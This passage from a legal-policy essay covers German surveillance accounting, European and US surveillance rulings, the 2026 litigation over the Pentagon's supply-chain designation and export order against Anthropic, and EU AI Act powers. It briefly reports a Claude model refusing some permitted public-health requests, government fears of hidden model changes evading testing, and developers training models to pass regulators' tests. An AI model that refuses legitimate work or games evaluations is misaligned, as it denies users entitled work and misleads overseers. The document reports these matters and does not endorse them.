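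The Free Democrats, then in opposition, asked parliament in 2020 for such an account in place of further restrictions on civil liberties. Ralf Poscher, a director of the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law in Freiburg, proposed periodic measurements of surveillance in *Konzept für ein periodisches Überwachungsbarometer*, a paper for parliament's interior committee. The coalition that took office in 2021 promised an account and an independent evaluation of the security laws by the end of 2023, but its justice and interior ministries awarded the institute the contract only in early 2024.

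The researchers collected the statutes under which federal and state authorities may monitor people. They found 3,228 powers and variants, according to heise online's *Monitoring*. They scored each power's intensity on nine criteria, such as how secret the monitoring is and whether it catches bystanders. They also scored the restraints on each power, such as how much suspicion officials need, whether they must later tell the person they monitored, and whether anyone independent checks them. Formulas turned these scores into a value for each power in each state and at the federal level. As the Max Planck Society's *What is the current state of Germany’s security laws?* (2025) explains, the criteria came from the Constitutional Court's case law, so a judge could recognize them.

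The account also needs to include how often officials use each power, because a power they never use places little burden on anyone. Poscher, Kilchling and Landerer (2022), in *Überwachungsbarometer für Deutschland*, designed the index to combine how intrusive a power is with how often officials use it, so each use of a more intrusive power counts for more.

This second half largely failed. The intelligence services refused to provide any figures, citing secrecy. Many police forces could not provide reliable ones because their computer systems do not record which legal power an officer relied on. Saarland is an exception because its police have had to state the legal power in applications since 2021. The researchers relied mostly on figures that were already public. In 2022, for example, airlines sent the federal police more than 424 million pieces of passenger data.

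The legal half did find that most powers fall in the middle range of severity. Bavaria has an unusually large number of relevant powers but tends to attach strict conditions to them, so a simple count would make it look worse than it is. The researchers also found no branch of government or state that was markedly inclined towards surveillance. Poscher added that the public worries a lot about police hacking into computers but pays little attention to how rarely they do it.

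Even with better records, the index would depend heavily on how many points each power is given. Suppose it multiplies each power's score by its number of uses and adds up the results. With invented figures, 80,000 look-ups of who owns an internet address, at one point each, contribute 80,000 points, while 50 cases of hacking, at ten points each, contribute 500. If police doubled their hacking, the national total would rise by less than 1 per cent. If each case of hacking scored 1,000 points instead, the same change would raise the total by 38 per cent. The Constitutional Court has ranked intrusions as more or less serious but has never said how many look-ups are as serious as one case of hacking.

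A sum of this kind also treats every power as separate. The 2005 judgment was about surveillance that becomes more intrusive in combination, as when a phone tap, a camera and a GPS receiver together reveal what none of them could alone. An index that ignored these combinations could still help a legislator track whether particular powers are spreading, but a judge could not use it to establish that the total had become unconstitutional.

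The institute delivered its results in January 2025. The ministries published them without comment on a Friday that spring, shortly before a new government took office. The new coalition's agreement did not mention continuing the project, but it promised to require providers to store internet addresses for three months, the sort of collection the account was supposed to help legislators assess. The institute's *Periodic Surveillance Barometer for Germany* describes an instrument that works only through long-term monitoring, but the project's main product so far is the pilot. According to the Daimler and Benz Foundation's *A barometer for state surveillance* (2026), Poscher was still promoting the method in a lecture in February 2026 and hoped it would eventually cover the whole European Union.

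The Constitutional Court does not appear ever to have struck down a law solely because of the total amount of surveillance. Doing so could be awkward, because the newest law might be the mildest and the main problem might be a law passed twenty years earlier. People can generally challenge a German statute directly only within a year of its taking effect, so the case would usually be about the newest law. The 2010 warning may have discouraged ministers from proposing some laws, but nobody can count proposals that were never made. On the available evidence, the total serves as an argument for stricter conditions on a new measure but has not yet served as a cap.

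### Challenging a law without proof of being watched

Reviewing surveillance as a whole is of little use if nobody can bring a case. In *Klass v. Germany* (1978), five German lawyers asked the Strasbourg court to review a 1968 law that let agencies open post and tap phones without always telling people afterwards. The government said that it had never monitored them. The court heard the case anyway. It held that the existence of the law could be enough to make someone a victim, because a state could otherwise escape review by keeping its surveillance secret.

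Easier access to a court allowed the five lawyers to get a ruling on the law's safeguards, but they lost because the judges found the safeguards adequate. The judges accepted supervision of the tapping by a parliamentary board and an independent commission, though they would have preferred a judge.

*Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015) turned the *Klass* principle into a clearer test. Russian mobile phone companies had to install equipment that gave the security service direct access to calls. Zakharov, the editor of a publishing company, had lost in the Russian courts because he could not prove that anyone had listened to his calls. The Strasbourg judges first asked whether the law could affect him, and it could, because it covered every phone user. They then asked whether he had an effective remedy in Russia. Under the test, an applicant can challenge a surveillance law just because it exists,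 unless their country offers an effective remedy, in which case they must show that something about their own situation puts them at risk. The plaintiffs whom the US Supreme Court turned away in *Clapper* would probably have got a hearing under this test.

Zakharov won unanimously, but relaxing the rules on who may sue does not make a government obey the judgment. Within two weeks, Russia gave its Constitutional Court the power to declare Strasbourg judgments unenforceable, and in 2022 the Council of Europe, the organization behind the Strasbourg court, expelled Russia.

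### When a rights court designs the procedure

The United Kingdom generally complies with Strasbourg judgments, so *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021) is a better test of what such a ruling can achieve. Campaign groups and journalists challenged its bulk interception of international communications, which Edward Snowden had revealed in 2013. The Grand Chamber, the court's most senior panel, divided bulk interception into stages and reasoned that the intrusion deepens at each one. An agency first collects and briefly stores a mass of messages, then searches them with selectors such as email addresses, has analysts read some of the results, and finally keeps or shares what they find.

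They therefore required "end-to-end safeguards". An authority independent of the executive must approve the operation at the start, when the agency defines the operation's purpose and scope. The agency must assess necessity and proportionality at every stage. An independent body must supervise the work, and another must be able to review it afterwards. National law must also limit how long agencies store material and when they may pass it to others.

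Most of these are structural limits, although the judges derived them from the right to private life. A rights court can therefore produce rules that work in advance. Britain's advance limits were inadequate in three ways: a government minister, not an independent authority, approved the warrants; applications did not describe the categories of selectors; and agency staff could use selectors tied to a particular person without prior internal approval. The judges praised the later supervision and complaints system but held that it did not make up for these gaps.

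The Strasbourg judges assessed whether the safeguards were good enough overall, whereas Germany's Constitutional Court asked legislators to add up the intrusions. A state can meet the Strasbourg test by improving its safeguards while it collects more and more data.

The most serious objection is that the judgment made bulk interception respectable. The Grand Chamber held that intercepting everyone's messages does not by itself violate the Convention. Judge Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque, who disagreed with much of the reasoning, wrote that the Court had "opened the gates for an electronic 'Big Brother' in Europe". A government that meets the Court's conditions can now answer critics by pointing to a human rights court's approval. In its 2010 judgment, the German court similarly explained how legislators could make six months of storage lawful.

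But if judges had refused to allow any bulk interception, governments might have ignored them, and the conditions do burden agencies. By 2021 Britain had already replaced the statute under review with one that requires a judge to approve bulk interception warrants. Campaigners failed to end the practice, but people whose messages the agencies would have collected anyway gained a check they had lacked.

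The EU's Court of Justice, a separate court in Luxembourg, has had more trouble maintaining a firm limit. In 2016 it ruled that states may not require companies to store everyone's communications records. In 2020 it allowed such storage during a serious threat to national security, and allowed general storage of internet addresses to fight serious crime. In 2024 it permitted the storage and use of those addresses against ordinary online copyright infringement, as long as officials could not use them to reconstruct people's private lives. The court loosened its limits in small steps, as a legislature can. Each exception came with careful conditions and a plausible reason, but together they let states store much more than the 2016 ruling had seemed to allow.

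### The American mosaic

American judges began to consider the cumulative effect of surveillance in a narrower way. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), investigators had tracked a suspected drug dealer's car by GPS for 28 days. An appeals court had reasoned that a month of journeys reveals far more than any single trip, as a mosaic shows a picture that no single tile contains. The Supreme Court decided the case on the ground that attaching the device was a trespass, but five justices, in separate opinions, accepted that long-term tracking was a search in itself. Justice Alito, writing for four of them, concluded that four weeks of tracking was long enough to count as a search, but he did not specify where the limit lay.

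*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) applied the idea to records of which phone masts a suspect's mobile had used. The Court held that obtaining seven days of these records was a search. It left open whether a shorter period might be exempt, which gave police some reason to request fewer than seven days.

*Chatrie*, the geofence case of June 2026, closed most of that gap for phone location data. According to the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), the central issue was whether a rule about days or months also covered a few hours. The government wanted a "grace period" of some hours, and Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the Supreme Court's majority, asked how often it would restart. If the limit were six hours, could an officer ask for 6 a.m. to noon and then start again at 12:30? If state and federal investigators were working on the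 same crime, would the allowed time double?

The German court had dealt with the last problem in 2005 through files and a shared register. Kagan avoided the arithmetic by holding that even two hours count. The facts supported her. At the second stage of the Virginia search, police received two hours of location data for nine people, including their movements outside the geofence, and the data showed trips to private homes, a school and a hospital. Google's records located a phone about 720 times a day, to within about 20 metres, whereas the mast records in *Carpenter* located one about 101 times a day, to an area of between one-eighth and four square miles.

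The appeals judges who must now rule on the warrant earlier split seven to seven on whether there had been a search at all. They must decide whether the police had probable cause at each of the three stages and described what they wanted precisely enough. They may also reconsider whether the officers' good faith makes the evidence admissible.

The American rule is easier to apply than the German one because nobody has to keep a running total. But a judge who receives an eleventh application about the same person may never learn about the other ten. Federal wiretap law partly addresses this by requiring applicants to disclose earlier wiretap requests they know of against the same person, but that duty does not extend to GPS trackers or location records. The mosaic reasoning never filled the gap either, because it combined the results of one tool over time, whereas the surveillance of Uzun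 combined many tools.

### Kerr's balance

The legal scholar Orin Kerr's *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2011) argues that American judges keep revising the rules on searches to try to preserve a rough balance between police power and privacy. When new technology makes evidence much easier for police to obtain, judges tighten the rules, as they did in 2001 by requiring a warrant to scan a house with a thermal imager. They loosen the rules when technology helps criminals. In 1925, the Supreme Court let police search cars without a warrant because a driver could drive away before a judge issued one.

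If Kerr is right, rights can check the gradual growth of state power without a surveillance account, because judges restore the balance whenever a new tool upsets it. *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* fit his theory well. Kagan quoted the Court's earlier aim of preserving the degree of privacy that existed when Americans adopted the Fourth Amendment.

The main challenge to this optimism is Alston and Carugati's point that corrections come late, as *Chatrie* did. Judges also have to choose which earlier balance to restore, and nobody measured that balance at the time. Two judges who sincerely apply the theory could disagree about whether a city full of licence plate readers restores what the village constable knew about his neighbours or goes far beyond it.

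In *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2012), Kerr advised judges to reject the mosaic approach. One problem he raised was that they would have to decide which kinds of surveillance to group together and over what period. He preferred that they settle the rule for one tool at a time. But if each correction leaves the police with slightly more power, ten corrections could leave them with much more, and no judge would have seen more than one-tenth of the change. Kerr's own theory also concerns shifts in technology and social practice. The 2024 expansion of section 702 worked by changing definitions, so a judge looking for a new tool would not have found one.

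## Two federal actions against Anthropic in 2026: one reached the courts, one did not

Definitions also decided much of a dispute in 2026 between the US government and Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. In February and March the government excluded Anthropic from defence work as a "supply chain risk". The company sued in two courts, won in one and lost in the other, partly because two statutes define that risk in different words. In June the government restricted two of Anthropic's newest models by private letter, then withdrew the restriction 18 days later, before any court had ruled on it.

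### The contract dispute

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by Judge Rita Lin on 27 August, gives the fullest account of how the dispute began. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 gave it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms of use always forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing them.

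In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its other restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The second argument is close to the worry about AI summaries of section 702 data. The Pentagon answered that the law and the military chain of command should set the limits on operations, and that a supplier should have no veto. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract.

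On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. He threatened to designate it a supply chain risk if it refused, or to use the Defense Production Act to obtain Claude without the restrictions. The act lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Lin later said that the two threats contradict each other, because a company cannot easily be both essential to national security and a danger to it.

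Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth followed with a post ordering the designation. The post also forbade any company that does business with the military to conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic", which would have barred a defence contractor from using Claude even to write its advertisements.

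Afterwards, on 2 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote a four-page memo explaining the risk. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract and said, "I think we are very close here."

### Two statutes for one risk

Hegseth relied on two statutes. Congress passed the older one, now 10 U.S.C. 3252, in 2010, when it feared that a globalized computer industry had left military systems open to attack. It lets the secretary exclude a supplier from the Pentagon's national security systems. The power was set to expire, but Congress made it permanent in 2018. That year Congress also passed the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which gives agency heads across the government a similar power under 41 U.S.C. 4713.

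| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Who can use the power | The secretary of defense | The head of any executive agency |
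| Where Anthropic sued | A federal trial court in San Francisco | The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Result | Designation set aside on 27 August | Designation upheld on 25 September |

Both statutes require the official to find in writing that excluding the supplier is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. These are structural limits meant to work in advance. The 2018 Act also gives a supplier notice and a chance to respond before its exclusion, unless the agency finds that an urgent national security interest requires immediate action. Hegseth, the official this protection was supposed to restrain, made that finding himself, which delayed the protection until after the exclusion.

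The 2018 Act also requires challenges to be filed directly with the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, within 60 days of the notice (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March.

### Judge Lin's ruling

Anthropic had no difficulty showing standing, because the government had named it, more than a hundred business customers had asked what the designation meant for them, and the company expected to lose billions of dollars in revenue that year. Judge Lin blocked the government's actions on 26 March, 17 days after Anthropic sued. Her order left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and buy from another supplier. Five months later, her final judgment set aside the designation under section 3252 and made the injunction permanent.

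On the statute, she held that a company that openly insists on contract terms does not fit a definition written for adversaries who sabotage or subvert. The Pentagon had relied mainly on a memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic's technical staff explained that a deployed model is static and that the company cannot access it. To change anything, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon tests before using. The government offered no evidence to the contrary. It argued instead that a future model might contain hidden changes that testing would miss, but conceded that this was true of any AI model.

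That left trust as the only difference between Anthropic and its competitors. The government said it could not trust Anthropic because of the contract restrictions, two incidents, and the company's public conduct. In one incident, the commercial version of Claude refused some of a public health agency's requests, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In the other, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use. Lin did not think either incident gave officials grounds to expect sabotage.

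She also found procedural breaches, which the government conceded. The record did not show what less intrusive measures the Pentagon had considered. The simplest was to end the contract, which Amodei had offered to help with. No statute allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from dealing with Anthropic on matters unrelated to military systems.

Lin could have stopped there but also ruled on Anthropic's rights. To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, a plaintiff must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech.

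Officials had supplied much of the evidence themselves. Hegseth's post accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance", and Michael's memo listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had risen. The two restrictions had been in force for about two years without the Pentagon calling them a security risk. Lin found no mention of a supply chain risk in the record until the argument became public.

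The government replied that it would have made the same assessment if Anthropic had refused the contract quietly. Lin did not believe this, partly because the government had argued in another filing that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said. If so, the risk would have existed even if Anthropic had signed, so the refusal cannot have created it. At the hearing, Lin asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract purely to silence criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment. The lawyer would not answer yes or no.

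She also held that the Fifth Amendment entitled Anthropic to notice and a chance to respond before the government excluded it. The company learned the factual basis for its designation only through the lawsuit. In an earlier exchange, Anthropic could have corrected the mistake about how its models work.

Only one of Anthropic's claims failed outright, its structural argument that the president's directive exceeded his authority under the separation of powers. Lin entered judgment for the government on that claim. She still ruled against the directive because it punished speech, so Anthropic stopped it by enforcing a right rather than by showing that the president had exceeded the limits of his office.

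### Why the government won in Washington

The D.C. Circuit judges were cautious from the beginning, refusing on 8 April to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act while they considered the case. They accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing military procurement during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The United States was then fighting Iran, and its forces were using Claude.

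Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion of 25 September, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. According to a detailed summary in National Law Review, the majority held that Anthropic was "manipulating" the product's design and operation by training Claude not to perform certain tasks. It read the statute as applying to what a supplier does to a product's function, whatever the supplier's reasons.

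This reading has a serious practical argument behind it. If software refuses a task, the military unit relying on it has the same problem whether the supplier is a foreign spy or a conscientious company. The Pentagon also had some reason to worry about Anthropic in particular. According to Michael, the company's leaders had said in December 2025 that the Pentagon could call them in real time to request an exception to one of the restrictions. Anthropic presumably meant this as a concession, but few commanders would want to depend on a phone call to a supplier in the middle of an operation. An AI model is also hard to inspect, because nobody can read through it like conventional code to see what it will refuse to do.

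The wording also gives the majority some support. In 2018, Congress wrote "any person" where the older statute had "an adversary". It attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list and added "extract data", which a supplier might do without hostile purpose. Katsas and Rao acknowledged that Lin had reasonably found no bad motive on Anthropic's part, but they distinguished her case because "subvert" suggests hostile intent more clearly than "manipulate".

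The majority also accepted Hegseth's finding that no less intrusive measure would be enough. Anthropic said that the designation had branded it a threat to national security, when the Pentagon could have just ended the contract. The majority thought that ending the contract for the same stated reasons would have damaged the company's reputation just as much, and noted that its valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the exclusion. They also allowed the Pentagon to exclude Claude entirely, because reviewing its uses system by system would have been slow, expensive and uncertain.

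On due process, the majority held that a hearing after the exclusion was enough because the government had a legitimate need to act quickly. The Pentagon did reconsider Anthropic's designation, and reaffirmed it on 3 June, three months after the notice (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*). But the department was reviewing its own decision during a lawsuit over it. It might well have reached the same result in February, but it would then have heard the company's technical evidence before publicly calling Anthropic dangerous.

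The majority rejected the free-speech claim because it saw no causal link between Anthropic's advocacy and its exclusion. The company had campaigned for AI safety for years, and the Pentagon had kept buying from it and negotiating with it. In the majority's view, the relationship changed because Anthropic refused a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential. Any buyer can turn down a supplier that refuses such a term, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

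### What "manipulate" now covers

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing she had said, "for the life of me," that she saw no evidence of malice, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In her dissent, she argues that a general phrase at the end of a list should take its meaning from the specific words before it. "Otherwise manipulate" comes after sabotage and malicious tampering, so it should cover other subversive or deceptive acts. If it covers any control over how a product works, the references to sabotage and malice add almost nothing, because a saboteur also controls how a product works.

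Her reading seems to fit a statute about supply chain security better than the majority's, which would cover a great deal of ordinary business. National Law Review points out that a company renting software online can cut off a customer who does not pay, and that most developers can change a program by sending an update. Either ability might now count as a supply chain risk. An agency would still have to find that exclusion was necessary and that no milder measure would work. But the majority accepted those findings from Hegseth with little resistance, so the requirement may not restrain the next secretary much.

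The meaning of "manipulate" could expand as that of "commerce" did after *Wickard*, though the 2018 Act covers only what the government buys, not the whole economy. A company can usually survive without government customers, but a smaller firm that sells mainly to the Pentagon could not, and it would be less able than Anthropic to pay for two lawsuits.

The rulings also describe the restrictions differently. Lin wrote that the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons were purely contractual, whereas the D.C. Circuit's reasoning depended on restrictions that Anthropic had built into Claude through training. These descriptions could both be true, because Anthropic uses both training and terms of use to protect Claude. But the difference affects how well the statute fits. Unlike training, a contract term changes only what the customer has promised, not what the product does, so it is hard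 to call it manipulation of the product's design or operation.

### Opposite answers on free speech

Some of the disagreement between Lin and the D.C. Circuit about retaliation may come from differences in what they reviewed. Lin considered the two social media posts and the boycott of Anthropic by military contractors, which gave her the most direct evidence of motive. The D.C. Circuit reviewed the determination under the 2018 Act, a drier document with a narrower effect.

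But they also drew opposite conclusions from the fact that the Pentagon went on negotiating while Anthropic criticized it in public. Lin took this to show that officials did not really believe the company would sabotage its own product, so the security reason was a pretext. Katsas and Rao thought it suggested that the Pentagon was not punishing anyone for speaking. Both inferences are reasonable. Michael may have wanted a deal while Hegseth wanted to make an example of the company, and a court has to decide whose motive counts as the government's.

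Retaliation claims will often be difficult because they require showing that officials acted for a forbidden reason. *Chatrie*, by contrast, protects even a short record of someone's movements, whatever the police intended. Officials can learn from Lin's judgment to write more carefully. If Hegseth had said nothing on social media and the memo had left out the press coverage, the same exclusion would have been much harder to challenge as retaliation. A definition that requires an adversary does not depend in the same way on how discreet officials are.

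### What remains in force

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarizes the petition, in which Anthropic argues that the majority turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". Anthropic also objects to the majority's view that the procedural shortfalls were harmless because hearing from the company first would not have changed Hegseth's mind. Under that reasoning, a duty to listen offers less protection the more determined an official is.

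The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That is hard to accept, because the ruling interprets a statute that covers every agency. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast. The court had not announced a decision by early December, and the case had not reached the Supreme Court.

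In California, the government had appealed the preliminary injunction in April but agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. National Law Review reports no further action after Lin's permanent injunction. Anthropic is therefore still subject to the designation under one of the two statutes, but not the other.

For military contractors, the surviving designation matters more. The Pentagon ordered its offices on 5 March to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The deadline passed on 1 September, more than three weeks before the D.C. Circuit decided whether the exclusion was lawful. The standard contract clause bars contractors from using an excluded product "as part of the performance of the contract". It is unclear whether this covers a payroll program that runs on Claude, or Claude inside another company's software. National Law Review predicts that some contractors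 will drop Anthropic entirely to be safe, voluntarily doing much of what Lin said Hegseth had no authority to order.

Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Michael went on television on 20 November, the day after Anthropic went public at a valuation of almost $2 trillion, and repeated that the company was a supply chain risk. He argued that weapons developers are the military's supply chain, so a supplier they cannot use puts that chain at risk. He said the restrictions covered battlefield management and weapons development in general, which is broader than the two limits in Lin's account. His argument is consistent with the D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 Act. It would make almost no sense under the 2010 definition, because a supplier that openly declines certain work is not secretly subverting anything.

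### The export order of June 2026

While both cases were pending, the government used a different power against Anthropic. On 12 June it sent the company a private letter requiring export licences before foreign nationals could access Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two of its newest models. Anthropic announced the order the same day and shut down both models for all users, including Americans. A partial release followed on 26 June, and the government withdrew the order on 30 June. In *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, written three days after the letter, former State Department legal adviser Egan (2026) treats the controls as unprecedented.

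The letter's effect was broader than its terms. American export rules can treat giving technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country. To comply, a company must know the nationality of everyone with access, which online services do not normally check. Its own engineers may be foreign nationals too. Shutting the models down for everybody was probably the only quick way Anthropic could be sure of complying. The government's letter therefore cut off Americans' access to two commercial products, although it did not order this.

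Its legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Commerce Department, which administers most of these controls, can impose a licence requirement on everyone by publishing a rule, or on one company by writing to it. A letter is faster and can keep sensitive information out of the public record, but competitors, customers and legislators may not know what the government has demanded or why unless the recipient tells them.

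Officials said they were acting because of a security flaw, which is the kind of case where a government most plausibly needs an immediate power. If people could exploit a flaw in a very capable model to cause serious harm, waiting months for a court, or even 30 days for the company's reply, would be too slow. An order that lasts 18 days and ends once officials are satisfied is also much milder than a permanent exclusion. But a rule about foreign nationals was an odd fit for the problem, because a flaw that endangers the public is not obviously safe when only Americans can exploit it. Officials may have chosen export law because it was the fastest power they had, rather than because the danger came from abroad.

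### Why no court ruled

Anthropic had fewer legal grounds for a challenge than it had in March. Most challenges to a federal agency rest on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside decisions that are arbitrary or exceed an agency's authority. Much of Lin's judgment rested on it. Section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act, at 50 U.S.C. 4821, exempts most export-control decisions from that Act's rules on consulting the public before issuing regulations and on review in court. Congress has treated these decisions as part of foreign policy, where the evidence may be secret and exported goods can't be called back.

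Courts can still hear some challenges despite this exemption. In *United States v. Bozarov* (1992), a federal appeals court upheld a similar exclusion in an earlier export statute, but said that people could still bring constitutional claims and claims that officials had exceeded their powers under the statute. Anthropic might have argued, for example, that someone who types a question into a model and reads the answer never receives the model itself. The Commerce Department had advised since 2009 that letting customers use computing power remotely is not in itself an export. A court could have found this argument persuasive, although older advice about renting computers does not settle how the law applies to AI models.

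Time was the greater obstacle. Lin had issued her first injunction very quickly, 17 days after Anthropic sued. If the company had sued over the export letter on the day it arrived, and another judge had moved equally fast, the ruling would have come on 29 June, one day before the government withdrew the order. Anthropic could get its models back sooner by addressing the officials' concern than by persuading a judge that they had no right to raise it.

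Once the order ended, a court no longer had the ordinary reason to act. Courts can sometimes decide a case after the government has backed down. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court let a man continue his lawsuit over the No Fly List even though the government had taken him off it, because the government had not shown that it would not put him back. But Fikre had sued before he was taken off the list. A company that sues after a restriction has ended has to show that a new one is imminent, and the government could reply that it had fixed the problem that led to the old one.

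The emergency tariffs lasted for about a year, which gave importers time to reach the Supreme Court. But officials who use a power for two or three weeks at a time can avoid review almost indefinitely, even if each use is expensive for the company. Courts can still hear cases about recurring harms that always end too soon for a lawsuit to finish, but a plaintiff must usually show that it expects to suffer the same harm again, which would have been difficult after a single letter.

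### The request to OpenAI

The government also asked OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main competitors, to limit GPT-5.6. Such a request leaves even less for a court to examine than a letter does. There is no statute to interpret, no finding to test against the evidence and no penalty for refusing. A company that agrees has no injury that a court would attribute to the government, and any customers who object have no order to challenge.

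Requests become unlawful when officials use threats to suppress speech. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a New York regulator could not coerce insurers into cutting ties with a gun-rights group to punish the group's views. Lin relied on this decision when she rejected the Pentagon's claim that its dispute with Anthropic was only about business. The decision would help OpenAI less, because a request to limit a model for safety reasons may have nothing to do with the company's opinions, and OpenAI would have to show that the request carried a threat.

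Officials had little need to make one. OpenAI could see from Anthropic's experience that the government was willing to exclude a company from defence work and to restrict its models by letter. A polite request can then have some of the force of an order, even if the person making it intends no pressure. A request can also be good government, because it is easier to refuse, adjust or abandon than a binding rule, and OpenAI may have agreed that caution was sensible. An outsider cannot tell whether a company cooperated willingly or complied under pressure, and the voluntary agreements that AI companies signed later in the year raise the same doubt.

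### The two actions compared

| | Supply-chain designation | Export order |
|---|---|---|
| Began | 27 February | 12 June |
| First court order in Anthropic's favour | 26 March, after 27 days | None |
| Rulings on whether it was lawful | 27 August and 25 September | None |
| Position in early December | Set aside under one statute, in force under the other | Withdrawn after 18 days |
| What it leaves for later cases | A broad reading of the 2018 Act, unless the full court or the Supreme Court changes it | No ruling and no public reasoning by a judge |

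Anthropic got complete relief sooner from the order that no court reviewed, which suggests that access to a court is not always what matters most to a company. But the relief depended on officials changing their minds, and they can still send another letter. The next company to receive one will have no judgment to cite on whether remote use of a model is an export, or on how serious a flaw must be to justify such an order.

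Anthropic's lawsuit has left the government with a clearer and wider power over every other contractor, much as Brutus feared. Before September, a lawyer could reasonably have advised a client that the 2018 Act covered only hostile suppliers. The D.C. Circuit majority read the Act more broadly, and its reading now governs every challenge to a designation under the Act, because all such challenges go to that court. Lin's judgment protects contractors who criticize the government, but it does not bind other courts.

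In San Francisco, constitutional rights brought down the president's directive, which the statutory arguments about Hegseth's designation could not reach. In Washington, the judges rejected every constitutional claim, and the outcome depended on how to read "manipulate". Even those judges thought the wording of the 2010 statute pointed to hostile intent, which they did not attribute to Anthropic. If that statute had been the only power available, Anthropic would probably have won in their court without needing to prove anything about free speech.

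A carefully worded limit therefore helped Anthropic where its rights did not, but only under the statute that contained it. Hegseth signed determinations under both statutes on the same day, so losing one made little difference to the Pentagon. Congress created this overlap when it kept the narrow 2010 power and added a wider one in 2018. It could close the gap by adding the word "adversary" to the newer Act, but the president, whose administration is defending the wider reading in court, could veto the change.

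## The European Union's AI Act: powers written down in advance

American officials restricted Anthropic's models by letter, using an export statute that Congress had not written with AI in mind. The European Union set out its powers over AI developers beforehand in its AI Act, in force since August 2024. The Act can be read as a small constitution for one regulator, the European Commission, which is the EU's executive. It lists what the Commission may do to companies that make general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and what it must do first. The Commission's AI Office carries out most of this work.

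### Four powers and their conditions

| Article | What the Commission may do | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | State the legal basis, the purpose, the deadline and the possible fines |
| 92 | Test a model, with access as deep as its source code | Consult a board of national representatives and give reasons |
| 93 | Require a company to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict or withdraw a model | Show that the measure is "necessary and appropriate" |
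| 101 | Fine a company up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Prove intent or negligence, and hear the company first |

The Commission usually has to try a milder power before a stronger one. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may test a model for compliance only if the information it already requested was insufficient. It can skip that step to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a danger on the scale of the whole EU.

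Article 93 matches its safeguards less carefully to the severity of each measure. The Commission can order a company to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. But the article's wording does not require an evaluation before the Commission takes the harsher step of removing the model from the market.

The European Commission filled in the details itself in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, which defines access to include a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and potentially everything the developer's own employees can reach. The Commission may also make the developer switch off logs that would record what officials do with the model. This stops the developer from studying the tests and training a model to pass them, but it also leaves the developer with no record of its own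 of how officials used their access.

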